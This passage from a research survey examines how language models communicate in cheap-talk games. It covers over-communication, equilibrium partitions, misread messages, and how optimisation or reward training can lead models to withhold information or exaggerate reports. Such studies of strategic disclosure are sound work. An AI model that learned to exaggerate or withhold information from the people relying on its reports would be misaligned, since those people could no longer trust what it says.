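The report may not be a lie. Suppose the state is 0.30, b is 0.12 and the model writes "0.42". This is false as a claim about the state but honest as a request, because 0.42 is the action the sender wants. The prompts called only for a short message, without specifying which kind. Blume and colleagues had already noted that nobody had systematically compared messages about the state with messages that suggest an action. Until someone does this with language models, the offset is weak evidence of either honesty or deceit.

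Human senders in laboratory experiments also often report the state plus some amount, according to *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games*, which examines whether over-communication depends on numerical messages. The language models, too, replied almost entirely in numbers. An answer in words, such as "fairly high", would have been vaguer whatever the sender's motive.

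The human and machine results cannot show whether people or language models over-communicate more, because the experiments differed. The largest bias the models faced was 0.12, about half the smallest positive bias in the experiment by Wang, Spezio and Camerer. People's over-communication is most striking in games where babbling is the only equilibrium, and the models played no such games. People also played for money over several rounds. Two papers on cheap talk between language models, *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) and *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), treat it as unsettled whether models reproduce, amplify or weaken human biases in communication. The first also repeats the mistaken claim that theory predicts only babbling once incentives diverge.

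### Could the models have played the equilibrium?

Hasani Balyani and colleagues also told the models how many intervals the best equilibrium has, to see whether they could work out the rest of it. The reasoning models named a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, depending on the model and the bias, while the four chat models almost never did.

This could mean that the reasoning models solved the game, or that they remembered a standard formula from their training data. To check, the researchers told the models to use two more intervals than any equilibrium allows. Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored the instruction in 9% to 35% of its messages and named an interval from the true equilibrium. The other models did so in at most 2% of messages, so GPT-5.5's good results with the correct number might only show that it can fill in a partition of a given size.

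Fitting a receiver to the messages is a useful test only if the receiver can read them, and misread messages nearly led to the opposite conclusion here. With the hint, some models wrote "Interval 7" and others gave the interval's end points, but the original receiver program treated the first number in each message as the same kind of quantity. GPT-5.5 stated the exact seven-interval partition at b = 0.01 in 80% of its messages, yet the program scored it as a sender with two intervals and information of 0.17. After a correction, the information score was 0.54. Another program, which compared messages by their general meaning, could not read numbers and scored nearly full disclosure as near-babbling.

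Using the equilibrium intervals raised the models' own losses in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias. This is because the program adjusts to whatever code the sender uses, so a vaguer code only adds to the receiver's error, and the sender shares that loss. Hasani Balyani and colleagues conclude that the models were not inclined to be vague in a setting where vagueness would not have helped them.

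That is true of a sender that must choose one code for all rounds, which is close to committing in advance, but not of a sender choosing a single message. Once the receiver has learned to subtract 0.12, a sender in state 0.30 that writes "0.54" gets the action it wants, 0.42. The models never faced a receiver that had adapted to them, so they had no chance to discover this.

### Models that adapt to their payoffs

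Optimising a model's behaviour for its payoff differs from describing the payoff to it. *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) optimised behaviour without changing the models. One language model played the sender and another the receiver, in scenarios such as recommendation letters and courtrooms. The strategies were prompts, which could set, for example, how much detail a letter gives about a student. The method keeps a collection of prompts for each side, finds the best mixture for both, adds a new prompt that does well against the other side's mixture, and repeats.

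Li and colleagues report that this reproduces the known solutions of classic persuasion games, such as the professor's rule of recommending some weak students along with the strong ones. Optimisation can therefore lead a language model to withhold information, even though it could easily describe each student accurately. But these senders commit to a rule in advance, so the result doesn't show what would happen in cheap talk, where senders make no such commitment.

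Training can also change what language models disclose. When Jha and colleagues trained small language models with individual rewards, many learned not to reveal their numbers, although they had the words to do so.

Agents without a language start by babbling, but a language model starts near full disclosure, so training under conflict would have to reduce the information it shares. Suppose b = 0.12, reports cannot exceed 1, and the sender and receiver take turns best-responding to each other. The receiver trusts the sender at first, so the sender reports θ + 0.12, and all states above 0.88 share the report "1". The receiver adjusts and the sender exaggerates further, so all states above 0.79 share the top report. After another round, all states above about 0.72 share it. In the best equilibrium, all states above 0.26 share one message. The exaggeration resembles the escalator in *The Algorithmic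 Advantage*, except that it starts from the ordinary meanings of numbers.

Communication between people has unravelled in a similar way. William Minozzi and Jonathan Woon had two senders report a number between −150 and 150 to one receiver. Each sender's bias was hidden from the other players. The senders exaggerated, and the receivers did well by averaging the two reports. Over 24 or 32 rounds, the exaggeration grew and communication broke down, but the senders still exaggerated much less than the models of limited reasoning and of learning from experience predicted.
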